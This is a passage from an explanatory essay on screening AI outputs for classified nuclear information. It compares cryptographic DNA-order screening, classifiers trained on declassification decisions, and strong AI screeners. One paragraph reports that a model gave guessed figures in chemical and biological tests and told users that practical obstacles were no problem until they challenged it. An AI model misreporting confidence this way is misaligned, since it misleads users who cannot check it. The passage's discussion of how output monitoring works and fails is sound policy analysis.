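Biologists have built a working system that checks material against a list that the person being checked is not allowed to see. Companies that make DNA to order want to refuse orders for dangerous viruses. A public list of everything to refuse would help people with bad intentions find the best candidates, much as a collection of only the articles that contain secrets would. Customers also want to keep their orders private, because a DNA sequence can be a valuable trade secret.

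SecureDNA, a free screening system run by a nonprofit foundation, uses cryptography to protect both the customer's order and the list of hazards. The DNA company's computer cuts an order into short overlapping pieces and disguises each one. Several separate servers, each holding part of a secret key, help turn the disguised pieces into scrambled codes. The system then compares these codes with a database of hazards scrambled in the same way. This hides the order from the key servers and the hazard list from the customer, and a thief who copied the database could not read it without the key servers' help. *A System Capable of Verifiably and Privately Screening Global DNA Synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes running the system on 67 million base pairs of DNA from companies in the United States, Europe and China.

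The same approach would let a company check users' conversations without showing them to the government, which would solve one problem that Anthropic and NNSA faced. But it relies on matching text against a list. DNA has four letters, and a dangerous sequence has a limited number of close variants that the designers can predict and add to the list. In English, the same fact can be worded in unlimited ways. A model can write "19 guards," "one guard short of twenty" or "three gates with four guards each, and seven more on the fence." A system that compares scrambled codes would need an entry for every wording, and could not do the addition in the last one.

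Other cryptographic methods can run a full classifier on encrypted text, though much more slowly. They hide the conversation and the classifier from people who shouldn't see them, but they still reveal the verdict. SecureDNA's customers likewise learn something about its list whenever the system rejects an order. Limits on the volume of orders slow down anyone who probes the list, but a short secret, such as a number of guards, would need much tighter limits than a long DNA sequence.

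### Machine-assisted declassification

The closest evidence on how well a program can learn to recognize secrets from cleared reviewers comes from government archives. In a trial that began in late 2022, the US State Department trained a program on its reviewers' past decisions about Confidential and Secret diplomatic cables, then ran it on cables from 1997. The department reported that the program's decisions matched those of human reviewers 97% to 99% of the time.

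A program can easily reach high agreement with reviewers who nearly always make the same decision. If they released 97 of every 100 cables, a program that released everything would agree with them 97% of the time and catch no secrets. A program that copied the reviewers' mistakes would also score well, because the figure measures agreement rather than correctness. DOE's audits of released records suggest that reviewers of diplomatic papers make mistakes about nuclear information.

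In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016), Souza, Coelho and colleagues tried to predict which of nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s, since made public, officials had originally classified. Their programs could identify 90% of the classified cables while wrongly flagging fewer than 11% of the others. They also found many cables that officials seemed to have classified needlessly or failed to classify.

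That result would be useful for an archive, where classified cables are common, but much less useful for AI outputs. At the same rates, a classifier would catch 36 of the 40 sensitive outputs in the 10,000, but it would also flag about 1,100 harmless ones. A reviewer who read 300 of the flagged outputs at random would find about 10 sensitive ones, half as many as by reading group 1 (looks alarming).

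The cables were probably easier to sort, too. The most informative features included high-level communications and subjects such as military operations, and an AI output has no sender or recipient whose rank suggests that it is sensitive. The State Department could also draw on years of decisions, while a company's reviewers might have confirmed only a few dozen sensitive outputs. An agency could train a sealed classifier on classified reports instead, but the classifier might learn to recognize the style of government reports and miss the same fact in a chatbot's conversational answer.

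### Whether a much stronger AI model could do without the secrets

A company could avoid all these arrangements if a sufficiently capable AI model could judge by itself how close an output is to classified knowledge. This is more plausible than it was a few years ago, because current models can replace much of the expertise that is based on public information.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an exercise in which five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist who had a doctorate with an expert in using language models. Two teams had a specialist in plant diseases, and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.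 Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

The same model also made mistakes that took considerable expertise to catch. In chemical and biological tests, some of its figures were guesses, and until users challenged it, it told them that practical obstacles were not a problem. Users who did not know what to challenge carried the errors forward, and an uncleared screener using such a model would do the same whenever the error concerned a classified fact. But later models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, so the case against AI screeners should not depend on them.

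Suppose a model could reason perfectly from everything ever published. How much classified information it could detect would depend on the kind of secret. Some classified facts follow from physics, so the model could calculate that a claim about weapons design is correct, then search the literature and find that nobody has published it. Such a claim is quite likely to be Restricted Data. An ordinary screener couldn't establish this, so a stronger model would detect more.

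Other classified facts record what a government chose to do, such as how many guards it posted or which of two workable methods it abandoned. No calculation can recover a choice that could have gone either way. The model might use job advertisements and budgets to narrow the number of guards from 10–20 to 17–20, but it could not check the result, because the real number is in a file it has never had access to.

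In the 10,000-output example, suppose that 12 of the 18 sensitive outputs in group 2 contain facts that follow from physics and 6 contain facts about government choices. The model flags all 12, along with 60 harmless outputs that are correct and unpublished but have never been classified by the government. Adding group 1 brings the total to 272 flagged outputs, including 32 of the 40 sensitive ones. The detection rate rises from 50% to 80%, and the reviewer has time to read all of them. The 6 outputs about government choices remain among 1,728 that the model cannot distinguish from one another. The split between 12 and 6 is invented, and only someone with the reference knowledge could determine the real one.

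A model that checks outputs this way could also produce secrets itself. To decide whether a claim about weapons design is correct, it has to work out the correct answer, which may be Restricted Data as soon as the model writes it down. The participants in the Nth Country Experiment needed clearances for the same reason. If a company had a very strong screener check 10,000 outputs, the screener's notes might contain more secrets than the outputs. Zhang and Henderson want the government to evaluate AI systems that could reconstruct nuclear secrets through their own research, which would include such a screener.

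Such a model is safest inside the secure system, where its notes would be no more of a problem than the other files. It could also have the classification guide, which would let it catch the 19 guards as well as the physics. A cleared reviewer could then use his 300 readings to check its verdicts, including some on outputs it had passed.
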